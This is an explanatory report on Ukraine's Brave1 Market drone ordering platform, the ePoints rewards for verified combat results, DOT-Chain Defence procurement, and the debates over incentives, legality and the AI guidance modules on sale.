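# Brave1 Market: how Ukrainian military units order drones and other equipment online

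## What Brave1 Market is and why Ukraine built it

Brave1 Market is a Ukrainian state website where military units choose and order drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and AI-enabled systems from Ukrainian manufacturers. Electronic warfare equipment jams or deceives radio links and navigation, or protects against such jamming. Units ordered more than 590,000 drones through the site in the first nine months of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Понад 590 тис БпЛА замовлено через Brave1 Market з початку року* (2026). They pay with budget money or with ePoints, which they earn for verified combat results through a state programme called Army of Drones Bonus. The points belong to the unit, not to individual soldiers, and can be spent only on Brave1 Market. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, runs the site and also gives grants to developers.

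### How units got drones before 2025

The Ukrainian state bought drones centrally and in bulk. In 2024 Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal announced another UAH 24 billion (roughly $600 million) for drones and said the state had already contracted a million, according to Militarnyi's *The Government has allocated UAH 24 billion to purchase drones*. The units that flew the drones had little control over which ones they received. In LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), an interview with the manager of a newer ordering system, the journalists recall that two years earlier units took what higher command allotted them. A platoon commander told Kabachynskyi, in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, that command spread drones evenly across units and that this could not keep up with demand as the fighting intensified.

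So units also looked elsewhere, including to donations. UNITED24's *Ukraine Raises an Army of Drones* (2022) announced a campaign to pay for drones, their upkeep and pilot training, which President Zelenskyy's fundraising platform opened on 1 July 2022 with the General Staff and the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Brigades also raised their own money, and some officers bought drones themselves. Oleh Huit, who now commands a drone brigade, bought his platoon's first drones in the summer of 2022, according to the President of Ukraine's *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones* (2026).

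Units also had unit funds, budget money they could spend themselves, and could sign contracts directly with a manufacturer, but first they had to find one. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation and the project's main sponsor, said that servicemen searched online or asked personal contacts or other units, as Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market* reported at the launch. He said soldiers often did not know about products already on sale that would have helped them. Yuliia Myrna, the site's project manager, told Frolova (2025), in *Ukraine's Brave1 Launches World's First Combat Tech Marketplace*, that many developers were just as poorly informed. In РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026), Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, describes the industry of that period as fragmented, with different parts of the armed forces working with different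 manufacturers and no manufacturer able to talk to every unit.

All three of these people built or ran the catalogue, and a catalogue solves a lack of information. Soldiers and procurement officials also had other complaints. The soldiers Kabachynskyi interviewed wanted more drones. Taras Chmut sits on the supervisory board of the Defence Procurement Agency, the Ministry of Defence body that signs and pays central contracts. In *Combat brigades received 500,000 items*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, he objects to buying for stock because a unit then receives "some drone" when it needs one with particular characteristics for its own stretch of front. A list of products does not relieve scarcity, and it helps a unit get the right drone only if the unit has money to buy what it chooses. This largely explains why the government did not stop at a catalogue.

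### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Transformation started Brave1 on 26 April 2023 with the Ministry of Defence, the General Staff, the ministries for the economy and for strategic industries, and the National Security and Defence Council. By the time Brave1 Market opened, the cluster had awarded more than 540 grants worth UAH 2.2 billion, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Market for Defense Innovation*. Hrytseniuk concedes that this money is barely noticeable beside state spending on finished equipment, but the hope is that a cheaper or better weapon pays it back at scale. Brave1's staff also draft legislation, including a recent law that removed value-added tax on imported ground robots. Since August 2025 they have also checked units' combat footage and awarded the points.

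The Ministry of Digital Transformation backed the project politically and, under a July 2025 arrangement, kept the power to set the points programme's policy and rules, according to hi-tech.ua's *Ukrainian military will be able to exchange hitting targets points for drones*. Fedorov left that ministry in January 2026 to become defence minister. Forces News's *Inside the military marketplace helping Ukraine to replenish its frontline more quickly* mentions the promotion, which matters for the system's politics because the minister who had championed the catalogue now headed the ministry whose agency signs the contracts.

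On 1 January 2026 the Ministry of Defence merged the Defence Procurement Agency with the State Logistics Operator, which had bought non-lethal supplies such as food and clothing, according to Janes (2026). The operator's staff had developed DOT-Chain Defence, the digital system the agency now uses to handle orders, deliveries and payments. The system is named after the operator's Ukrainian initials, DOT.

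DELTA is the military's situational awareness system, which units use to share a picture of the battlefield. They also upload the video evidence for their points to it, and log in through it to see the part of Brave1 Market that is closed to the public.

### How the system came together

Army of Drones Bonus began in 2024, though sources disagree on the date. dev.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, says the points started in 2025, while Kabachynskyi writes "late 2024". *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025) reports that the programme had started more than ten months before an announcement Fedorov made on 10 July 2025, which means by about 10 September 2024. Official statistics in Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* fit this, since they compare the programme's results for September 2025 with those for October 2024. The 2025 date probably comes from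 the relaunch that August, when units first spent points on Brave1 Market.

In the programme's first year, the State Service for Special Communications, the government's communications security agency, ran nearly all of it. Its staff checked the evidence of hits, took units' requests, signed contracts with suppliers, received the goods and passed them on to the front, according to Mezha's *"E-points" for destroyed Russian equipment will now be overseen by the Ministry*. Units were therefore exchanging points for drones well before they could do so through a website.

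Fedorov presented Brave1 Market on 28 April 2025 at a defence technology conference in Kyiv. It listed more than 1,000 items, including drones, ground robots, electronic warfare systems, software, components and munitions. Anyone with an account on Diia, the government's digital services portal, could browse the public catalogue. A second catalogue, with sensitive products, was open only to verified military personnel through DELTA. The site listed both codified products, which the state has formally approved for use by the armed forces and given a supply code, and uncodified ones. Myrna said the site included uncodified equipment because some of it proves effective at the front before the paperwork is complete.

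Fedorov called the site "the Amazon for the military", and journalists have repeated the phrase. The comparison was generous at launch, when the site had no checkout. Rozouvan noted in *Ukraine's Brave1 launches 'Amazon-style' marketplace for purchasing defence equipment* that buyers still had to contact the manufacturer directly to arrange a purchase. Units paid from their own funds and negotiated their own contracts, much as before, but they now had a list of products to start from. Frolova described the site as still a minimum viable product, a first version with only the essential functions.

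Two decisions in July 2025 turned the list into an ordering system. The Cabinet of Ministers adopted a resolution that let units spend points on Brave1 Market and made Brave1 responsible for checking hits, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. The same month, the Ministry of Defence began piloting DOT-Chain Defence. Twelve combat brigades could order FPV drones through it, according to the Defence Procurement Agency's *DPA expands the range of drones available* (2025). An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, usually as a one-way weapon. The brigades placed their first orders on 31 July, Janes reported. The new points model followed on 4 August, according to the Defence Procurement Agency's *UAH 266 Million Worth of Equipment Delivered Through the Army of Drones* (2025). Units could spend points they had earned in June and any left over from earlier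 months.

Brave1 has kept adding to the site. By early 2026 the site listed over 2,600 products from more than 600 manufacturers. In January 2026 manufacturers gained access to data on how their own products perform in combat, according to DSEI Gateway's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market allows suppliers to track kit performance* (2026). Delo.ua's *Підрозділи зможуть купувати товари на Brave1 Market за власні кошти* reports that in July 2026 Brave1 opened a buyer's account that lets units order with their own funds as well as with points. A month later Brave1 added orders for drones built to a unit's own specification, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*.

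### Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence

Press reports call both Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence "the marketplace". Forces News uses the term for Brave1 Market, while h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) uses it for DOT-Chain Defence. *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (Mukhina, 2026) uses "online arms store" to mean DOT-Chain Defence. None of these uses is wrong, because DOT-Chain Defence processes the points orders that units place on Brave1 Market and also has its own storefront.

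Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence have clearly separate roles in orders made with points. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, describes Brave1 Market as the product catalogue and the accounts where units see their points and past orders, and DOT-Chain Defence as the place to manage orders, logistics and documents. Of the eight steps the ministry lists, the Ministry of Digital Transformation and Brave1 are responsible for the first four, from logging in and submitting evidence to confirming an order, and the Defence Procurement Agency is responsible for the rest, from tracking the order to the signatures that release payment. The order moves from Brave1 Market to DOT-Chain Defence once the unit's buyer has confirmed it.

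The Defence Procurement Agency's manual for suppliers, *Як виробникам доєднатись до маркетплейсу зброї DOT-Chain Defence*, describes a separate programme in which the state gives each participating unit a money balance to spend in DOT-Chain Defence's own catalogue, without using Brave1 Market. Orders from Brave1 Market also go through DOT-Chain Defence, where manufacturers see them. In both cases, the unit chooses what to order, and the agency signs the contract and pays.

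The exception is equipment that units buy with their own funds. When Brave1 Market opened, these units used the site as a directory and then signed their own contracts without the agency. Arsen Zhumadilov, the agency's director, thinks this is a poor way to buy at scale because brigades have to organise procurement themselves and manufacturers have to deal with hundreds of different contracts and procedures. In LB.ua's *Marketplace or tender?* (2026), he points out that Drone Line, a grouping of leading drone units that used to buy directly from manufacturers, has since joined DOT-Chain Defence. He is speaking for his agency's own system, but the switch by a group of experienced buyers is better evidence than his argument alone.

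The two catalogues overlap but are not identical. When the agency wrote its manual, DOT-Chain Defence's own catalogue held only codified drones, while units could also spend points on electronic warfare equipment, ground robots and small uncodified FPV drones. The agency has since added electronic warfare equipment, ground robots and drone munitions to DOT-Chain Defence. Units can spend points only on products that Brave1 Market marks as eligible, and the manufacturers of those products must first have passed the agency's checks and signed a framework agreement with it. Manufacturers treat the two as separate places to sell. The German company Quantum Systems announced that it had joined both, according to Militarnyi's *Quantum Systems Drones Now Available on Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Marketplaces*. This appears to conflict with the Forces News report that Brave1 Market features only Ukrainian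 manufacturers. Zhumadilov says that the agency has turned away foreign manufacturers offering imported products, so eligibility may depend on where a company makes its drones rather than who owns it.

By November 2026, units had received over 1.5 million drones and other items through DOT-Chain Defence, h.ua reports. Orders placed with points on Brave1 Market also go through this system, so adding the two systems' totals together risks counting the same drone twice.

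Both systems also remain smaller than the central supply they supplement. According to h.ua, only one in five of the drones the agency has bought reached units through DOT-Chain Defence, and Zhumadilov confirmed in June 2026 that most orders still come from the General Staff. However, units' choices now influence those orders. Since March 2026, the General Staff has been able to pick only products that appear in a Ministry of Defence ranking, which takes into account a product's combat record and its orders on Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence.

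## How units earn points, and what the points reward

A unit earns points by filming what it has done and submitting the footage through DELTA. Every claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to the Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, from May 2026. The article describes two clips that the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard assault unit, submitted after killing a Russian soldier that April. The attack drone's video cuts out as the drone reaches him, and a surveillance drone's video shows his body in the field. A one-way drone destroys its own camera on impact, so a crew usually needs another drone overhead to film the result.

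### How analysts check a claim

Around the time Brave1 took over the checking in the summer of 2025, an analyst in Kyiv who used the name Volodia told the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that his team reviewed thousands of hits a day. They classed each as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. He found artillery the hardest, because Russian crews are good at hiding their guns. Once the analysts accept a claim, the points go into the unit's balance on Brave1 Market.

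The workload has grown since then. Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That is about three times the daily average for 2025, when drones struck nearly 820,000 targets, according to the President of Ukraine.

Analysts reject many of the claims that some units submit. Robert Brovdi commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's drone branch. In an interview summarised in dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*, he said that analysts had rejected 40 of every 100 targets some units submitted in April 2026. He did not name the units. His branch has since put auditors in command posts to check material before it goes to the official verifiers, and a pilot may have to fly another reconnaissance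 mission to confirm a kill.

The 40% figure is for the worst units, and no rejection rate for the whole programme seems to be public. A rejected claim may still be true. Brovdi says about 20% of hits never count because nobody can confirm them, for instance when a drone brings down a building with soldiers inside. A unit with a high rejection rate may be exaggerating, or it may lack a second drone to film with.

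Some disputes are about who made the hit. Dymytro, a soldier, complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck vehicles already out of action to earn more points. DELTA stores a crew number with each strike, which helps when only one crew was involved. It is unclear how the analysts divide the credit when two crews hit the same vehicle.

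In May 2026 Russian channels made a much bigger accusation, circulating a video alleging that Ukrainian soldiers upload old or AI-generated footage bought from a site called StrikeVidMarket. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found no working site of that name and reported that a detection tool rated the narrator's voice 99.3% likely to be synthetic. Ukrinform is a Ukrainian state agency, and debunking one video does not prove that nobody cheats. Brovdi's complaint about his own side is better evidence of how large the problem is.

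### What each result is worth

The full current list of values is classified, and outsiders know only those that officials and soldiers have mentioned. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, collected the most complete set in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026). The table puts his January 2026 figures beside those reported earlier by Kabachynskyi, the BBC and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (2025). The last column draws mainly on Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, which takes its figures from Hrytseniuk. A dash means none of these sources gives a value.

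| Result | Spring and summer 2025 | January 2026 | Spring and summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 | 12 for any casualty |
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 | 12 for any casualty |
| Soldier captured | 10 times a kill | 120 | – |
| Drone operator wounded | – | 15 | – |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | 25 | twice an infantryman |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 (8 in one newspaper report) | 40 | 40 |
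| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 70 | – |

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2025 that a destroyed tank earned 8 points. Brave1 had told the BBC it was 40 only weeks before, and Hrytseniuk gave 40 again in 2026, so the 8 is probably a mistake. The values for drone operators are harder to reconcile. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that killing an operator would now earn twice as much as killing an infantryman, but earlier reports had already put the values at 25 and 12 points. Either the classified values had changed in the meantime or the earlier reports were wrong.

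The clearest trend is the rise in points for killing infantry. Brave1 told the BBC that killing a soldier had once earned 2 points and by July 2025 earned 6. The government doubled that to 12 in September. Destroying a tank still earned 40, so a tank went from being worth nearly seven soldiers to just over three. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that the change was a response to conditions on the battlefield, where Russian forces had pulled their equipment out of the drones' reach and were sending small groups of infantry forward instead.

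The government has also widened the range of work that earns points. In September 2025 it added supply missions by ground robots to a list that already included artillery strikes and mine-laying, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. Reconnaissance followed that autumn. In March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence added snipers, army aviation and mobile fire groups, the small teams that shoot down drones, according to its announcement *Updated e-Points system*. It also introduced a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, to identify and spread successful tactics faster.

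The most recent change, on 4 December 2026, gave short-range air defence units five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for a piston-engined Shahed, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026).

Two of the highest-scoring results save lives. A unit earns ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners, Volodia told the BBC. Evacuating a wounded comrade by ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position, according to *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026). The commander of the National Guard listed reconnaissance, robotic supply and evacuation among the sources of the 1.7 million points his units had accumulated by November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона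 балів за бойові результати* (2026).

### Which units earn the most

Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May 2026. Petrov reports that the Security Service's Special Operations Centre "A" earned 101,074 and the 414th Brigade, known as Madyar's Birds after Brovdi's call sign, earned 66,718. Together they earned about 18% of the total. More than 400 units received equipment through Brave1 Market in its first year. If 400 units had split May's points equally, each would have received about 2,300. Centre "A" earned about 44 times that amount.

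These totals are a poor measure of skill, because a brigade has far more crews than a battalion. Points per crew would be a fairer measure. Brovdi sets his own branch's target per crew, at ten confirmed hits a month, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026).

The ministry nevertheless publishes rankings by points earned. Hrytseniuk says his staff study the units at the top for methods worth copying and try to help those at the bottom. There is some evidence that the ranking helps identify good units that would otherwise go unnoticed. Kabachynskyi obtained the top ten for January and February 2025 and found that half of them were almost unknown to the public. A member of one little-known brigade said his teams no longer had to raise money from donors.

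Fedorov, quoted in The Independent's *Ukraine military using video game-style reward system*, described the programme as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which units that kill infantry earn drones to kill more. He meant this as praise, but the cycle puts units that start behind at a disadvantage. A unit that is short of drones, or that holds a quiet stretch of front, will earn little however good its pilots are. Most drones still reach units through central supply, which reduces this disadvantage.

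Individual soldiers can also benefit from verified hits, even though the points belong to the unit. Maksym Bohachuk, who commands a drone battalion in the 59th Brigade, says in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that operators regularly receive separate cash payments for destroyed equipment, depending on their unit's command. Mezha reports that the programme can also lead to state awards and leave.

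### Does the incentive steer units well?

Hrytseniuk sums up the programme as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The state has too few drones for everyone, so it sends extra ones to the units that have done the most damage with them. Fedorov adds that the point values are also a way to steer units. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," he told the BBC. According to Mills in *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*, Fedorov championed the programme from two ministries until he lost his post as defence minister in July 2026.

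Some soldiers agree with him. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that the points scheme motivated his worn-out comrades when hardly anything else still did. Another doubted that it would stop anyone deserting.

dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* reports the best-known case against the programme, made in November 2025 by Vitaliy Deynega, who founded Come Back Alive, a large charity that equips the army. He asked why Ukraine was still losing towns if its units had become so much more effective. His answer was that no unit earns points for holding Pokrovsk, the besieged town in the Donetsk region, or for keeping Russian forces from outflanking it. Crews go after whatever earns the most points, he argued, so a table of coefficients determines priorities that a commander should set. He doubted that one table could suit every part of the front. He also called the system a kind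 of "financial pyramid", because units might earn points faster than the state could find drones and money to honour them.

The loss of towns is weak evidence here, since Ukraine could lose ground for many reasons unrelated to points. The claim about priorities is stronger, because soldiers had described the same thing that August in replies to a social media post by Fedorov, which dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collected. One compared his colleagues to boys who get the ball and run straight for goal without passing. He said that when reconnaissance crews, who earned nothing at the time, found a target, everyone would fly at it, and that friendly drones had collided and exploded. Others wrote that units shared less information than before and that commanders put the rating ahead of the work. dev.ua could not always confirm the commenters' military service, but their accounts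 fit what Dymytro told the BBC.

Al-Majdalani explains the pattern with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Confirmed hits are a reasonable sign of an effective unit when units aren't rewarded for them. When equipment depends on hits, a crew has reason to pick targets that score well even if they matter little, or to send a third drone at a vehicle that two others have already hit. It also has less reason to do work that is hard to film or count. He offers no data on how often this happens. Some repeat strikes make military sense, because an army can recover and repair a disabled tank.

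Several later changes answer parts of this criticism. Reconnaissance now earns points, so the crew that finds a target can gain from reporting it. DELTA also ranks units on reconnaissance, and the 413th Regiment came first in March and April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* (2026). Supply and evacuation by robot earn points too, which somewhat weakens Deynega's complaint that useful drone work went unrewarded.

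His objection about holding ground still stands. In January 2026 the ministry said it planned to bring front-line infantry into the programme later, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program*. The additions the ministry announced that March did not include them. It is hard to see how the present model could include them, since a platoon that keeps its position for a month may have nothing to film.

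The government has kept up with the cost so far. In September 2025 it moved just over UAH 2 billion in unspent tax revenue into the programme, according to *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, and by March 2026 units had placed orders worth more than UAH 20 billion. But each new category or higher point value creates more claims on the budget, so the risk Deynega described returns whenever the ministry changes the table.

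The ministry has done the least about rivalry between units. It still ranks them by total points, and none of the announced changes rewards two units for working together.

### Did points raise Russian losses?

Ukrainian officials say the programme works, and the figures they cite have risen. Digital State UA reported that drones "eliminated" over 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Other reports of the same figure specify that it includes the wounded. The monthly total reached 35,000 in December, which President Zelenskyy credited to the points system, and 35,200 in April 2026.

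The Independent links the first of these increases to the doubled reward for infantry. That link is doubtful because the government doubled the reward only in September, the last month of an eleven-month comparison. The higher reward is a more plausible cause of the near-doubling between September and December, but other things also changed that autumn.

Part of the rise in recorded casualties may come from more units taking part. Officials told The Guardian that 400 drone units were competing, up from 95 in August (*Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, 2025). If four times as many units submit footage, the recorded total will rise even if no crew flies any differently. But Fedorov had told the BBC in July that 90–95% of fighting units already took part. Both statements can be true if the figure of 95 counts only units that had joined the new ordering model, which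 began that August. In that case, the growth in participation would explain less of the rise in casualties than it seems to.

Russian tactics are another likely cause. More infantry on foot and on motorcycles gave drone crews more people to hit, and Hrytseniuk said this was why the reward was raised. Russian losses also tend to climb in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in, although they were still high in April.

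One weakness of the figures is that they come from the same claims that earn units points. Units now have more reason to film their hits than they once did, so part of the increase may be better record-keeping. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that exact Russian losses are difficult to confirm, though he thinks the trend is real.

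Points probably shifted some effort towards infantry, since both soldiers who like the programme and those who dislike it say crews respond to the point values. How many casualties this added is unknown. A better test would compare monthly hits on infantry with monthly hits on targets whose value stayed the same, before and after September 2025. DELTA should hold the data for this. The ministry's annual total, in which almost 240,000 of 820,000 reports concern personnel, is too coarse to show a change.

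### The legal and moral dispute

Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, both US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the programme can encourage soldiers to obey the law of armed conflict, because units have to document their strikes and investigators can later use the footage. Bird and Lukomski concede that a unit might not submit a doubtful strike, and that crews chasing points might attack on incomplete information.

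Alcala concludes that Ukraine's rewards for killing do not amount to outlawry, which means stripping enemies of legal protection and inviting others to kill them, because Ukraine rewards only attacks that the law already permits. The British military manual is stricter, prohibiting "offers of rewards for the killing or wounding of all enemies" but allowing rewards for capturing them unharmed. On a plain reading, that would rule out the 12 points for a dead soldier and permit the 120 for a prisoner.

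Neither article gives enough attention to the gap between 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him. A crew that has wounded a soldier gains four more points if he dies, which gives it a reason to strike again, but a second strike on someone too badly hurt to fight would be a war crime. The much larger reward for capture gives crews a reason to keep him alive, but only where capture is possible.

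In a 2026 article in the journal *International Politics*, Murphy thinks the comparison with video games is misleading. He sees the programme as a reform of procurement and logistics, but accepts that it raises real moral and psychological questions. Dymytro objects to the exchange itself, which he called a habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death."

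## How a unit chooses, pays for and receives equipment

The 3rd Assault Brigade was the first unit to receive drones it had ordered with points on Brave1 Market. A brigade representative said they arrived six days after the order, according to dev.ua's *The 3rd Assault Brigade was the first to exchange e-Points for drones*. The fastest delivery in the system's first month, as of 25 August 2025, took five days, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025).

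### Logging in and browsing

Anyone can open the site's landing page, but users must log in through Diia or DELTA to see the products. In June 2025, ammunition was the only category closed entirely to the public, according to the Donetsk Regional State Administration's *In Ukraine, a direct action marketplace Brave1 Market has been launched* (2025). Manufacturers decide which specifications to publish and can show some of them only to verified military personnel.

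Civilian users of the site include volunteers, charities and regional administrations. Their access helps units that depend on donations, because a charity can look up the exact product a unit has asked for.

The catalogue had more than 1,400 products by 6 June 2025. Components were the largest group, with over 360 items such as thermal imagers, engines and navigation systems. The catalogue also included more than 300 drones, 250 electronic warfare systems and 80 ground robots. Over 20 of the drones were controlled through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so radio jamming did not affect them. Most of the ground robots carried supplies, and those that fire weapons were the least common. Rozouvan said at the launch that the site does not sell food or clothing.

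### How a product gets listed

Manufacturers can list a product for free and without a supply code. To sell it for points, a manufacturer also emails its documents to the Defence Procurement Agency, as separate files totalling no more than 35 megabytes, and signs a contract with the agency.

Codification rules are also stricter for purchases made with points. Under the July 2025 resolution, the only uncodified products units could buy with points were Ukrainian-made FPV drones. The agency's manual for suppliers is worded more loosely, so the maker of an uncodified ground robot may want to check whether units can buy it with points before counting on such orders.

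These extra conditions help explain why units can buy far fewer products with points than they can browse. When the 3rd Assault Brigade's drones arrived, points could buy just over 150 models from about 40 manufacturers, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. UNN's *Amazon for war* reported that the number had passed 200 by the time units had spent points worth UAH 8.5 billion. By June 2026 it was over 800, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. That is still less than a third of the 2,600 products the whole site listed at the start of the year.

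Since 2026, units have also been able to spend points on parts and software. Ukrinform's *Electronic points can now be exchanged for drone parts and technology* lists cameras, receivers, signal repeaters, navigation devices and release systems among the available items. A crew whose drones have the wrong radio for its part of the front can now order a different radio and keep the drones.

### What "AI-enabled" means in the catalogue

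In June 2025 the site's artificial intelligence category had more than 20 modules that a buyer adds to a drone. The Donetsk Regional State Administration lists their functions as automatic target recognition, guidance, and optical stabilisation on a chosen point.

The guidance modules are for FPV drones, which often lose their radio link to jamming before they reach the target. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the screen. The software records what the target looks like, then keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the target moves or the pilot loses contact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) calls this machine vision and stresses that such drones could not tell targets apart by themselves, so a person still had to choose what to hit.

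"Automatic target recognition" is a vaguer description. It could mean software that points out possible vehicles to a pilot, or software that picks one and attacks it. A buyer would need to ask the manufacturer which the module does and whether the pilot can call off the attack.

How well a module works is also hard to judge from a listing. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. It generally worked better on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. Russia had similar problems. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. Developers have had a year and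 a half to improve the technology since the manufacturer's complaint, so it is a poor guide to the modules on sale now. Given these past problems, buyers can still ask at what distance the lock works, whether it holds on a moving target, and how often it jumps to something else.

No published account of how products get onto Brave1 Market mentions a test of the AI function. A product's supply code shows that the state has approved it for use, but not how often it holds its lock on a target. Buyers have the specifications the manufacturer chose to publish, and they can contact the developer directly.

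Combat results would be more useful to a unit choosing equipment. When Brave1 took over checking hits, Fedorov said it would also analyse how each technology performs in combat, as Litnarovych and Frolova reported. Manufacturers can now see the results for their own products, but it is unclear whether a unit can compare the results of two guidance modules before choosing one. The safest course is probably to order a few and try them, and the ministry lists the chance to evaluate new products among the system's benefits.

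### Paying with points

After the unit's buyer confirms a points order, the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract, pays the manufacturer and manages the logistics, dev.ua reported when the government announced the model. The manufacturer sends the goods straight to the unit. DOT-Chain Defence generates the paperwork, including the contract, the invoice and the certificate the unit signs on receipt.

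The ministry describes this as ordering "directly with the manufacturer". The unit does choose the manufacturer's product and receive it directly from the manufacturer, but the contract is not between the two. The manufacturer never receives points. A point is in effect a claim on the ministry's budget, and the manufacturer is paid only if that budget has money available.

Part of the programme's funding comes from income tax on the pay of soldiers and police, which Ukrainians call the "military tax". From 24 June 2026 a new law required the ministry to agree its general plans for that revenue with parliament's national security committee. The committee did not receive the ministry's letter until 10 September, РБК-Україна reported. By then an association of arms manufacturers was complaining that payments were months late and that the state owed some companies hundreds of millions of hryvnias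 for equipment they had delivered.

The ministry gave other reasons for the delay. It planned to refinance the programme with European Union loans, which meant extra procedures, and it was changing the points system. It promised to pay everything it owed and said the budget had enough money for the rest of the year. The committee pointed out that some of the programme's money comes from budget lines that do not need its approval, so the late letter probably does not explain the whole delay.

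Late payment does not affect the unit at first, since it already has its drones. But the manufacturer still has to pay for parts and wages in the meantime, and a small company may be unable to build the next batch. Earlier in the year, Fedorov had introduced advance payments of up to 70% for points orders, which should reduce this risk for companies that receive them.

### Paying with unit funds

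A unit can also pay with its own budget money. Cabinet Resolution 1275 sets the rules for defence procurement under martial law, and units use it to order directly from manufacturers. In 2025 the state allotted UAH 60 billion (about $1.4 billion) for all purchases with unit funds, whether or not the unit had found the product on Brave1 Market.

Unit funds can pay for things other than drones. In August 2025, President Zelenskyy's office announced that combat brigades would soon be able to buy pickup trucks and quad bikes with direct funding (President of Ukraine, *Direct Funding for the Purchase of Pickup Trucks*, 2025).

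The drawback is that the unit has to handle the purchase itself, which takes some expertise. Yurii Popyk (2024), a military lawyer, wrote a purchasing guide for units at the initiative of a Ministry of Defence reform office and also works on a project that trains units' buyers.

With the purchaser's account, which Brave1 opened in July 2026, these buyers no longer have to arrange each order off the site. The ministry says the account gives all units the same procedure and makes every purchase traceable. Delo.ua reported that units had used it for 22 orders by the time the ministry announced it. The orders totaled almost UAH 19 million, an average of about UAH 860,000 each. The total is tiny compared with the UAH 60 billion of the year before, but the account had only just opened.

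The table compares the two ways to pay with the custom orders that Brave1 added in August 2026.

| | ePoints | Unit funds | Custom order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a unit can order | Products marked as eligible, now including parts and software | Products in the catalogue, by agreement with the manufacturer | FPV drones and fixed-wing interceptors built to the unit's specification |
| Uncodified products | FPV drones, under the July 2025 rules | Yes | Yes |
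| Who signs the contract | Defence Procurement Agency | The unit | The unit |
| Who pays the manufacturer | Defence Procurement Agency | The unit | The unit, from its own funds |

### Ordering a drone to specification

To place a custom order, a unit's buyer fills in a request with the quantity, delivery date and characteristics of the drone. The buyer can choose from more than 17 characteristics, including the type of radio link, the camera, the payload and the flight time. The site automatically sends the request to potential suppliers, who can make an offer or ignore it.

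The buyer doesn't see which company made which offer and has to judge the offers on technical data alone, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s top military marketplace has processed $235 million in orders* adds that the manufacturers don't know which unit is asking. If several offers match on every characteristic, the site runs an automatic auction and the lowest price wins. The unit then signs a contract with the winner.

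Hiding manufacturers' names makes it harder for a buyer to favour a friend's company, but it also stops buyers from avoiding a manufacturer that delivered late or sent faulty drones last time. A dishonest buyer could still copy the specifications of one company's existing drone into the request, so that only that company can match them.

The auction may also run less often than expected, because it needs at least two identical offers. Drones have so many characteristics that two manufacturers could easily offer models that differ slightly in payload or flight time. The unit would then choose between them on technical grounds, and it is unclear how much price would matter.

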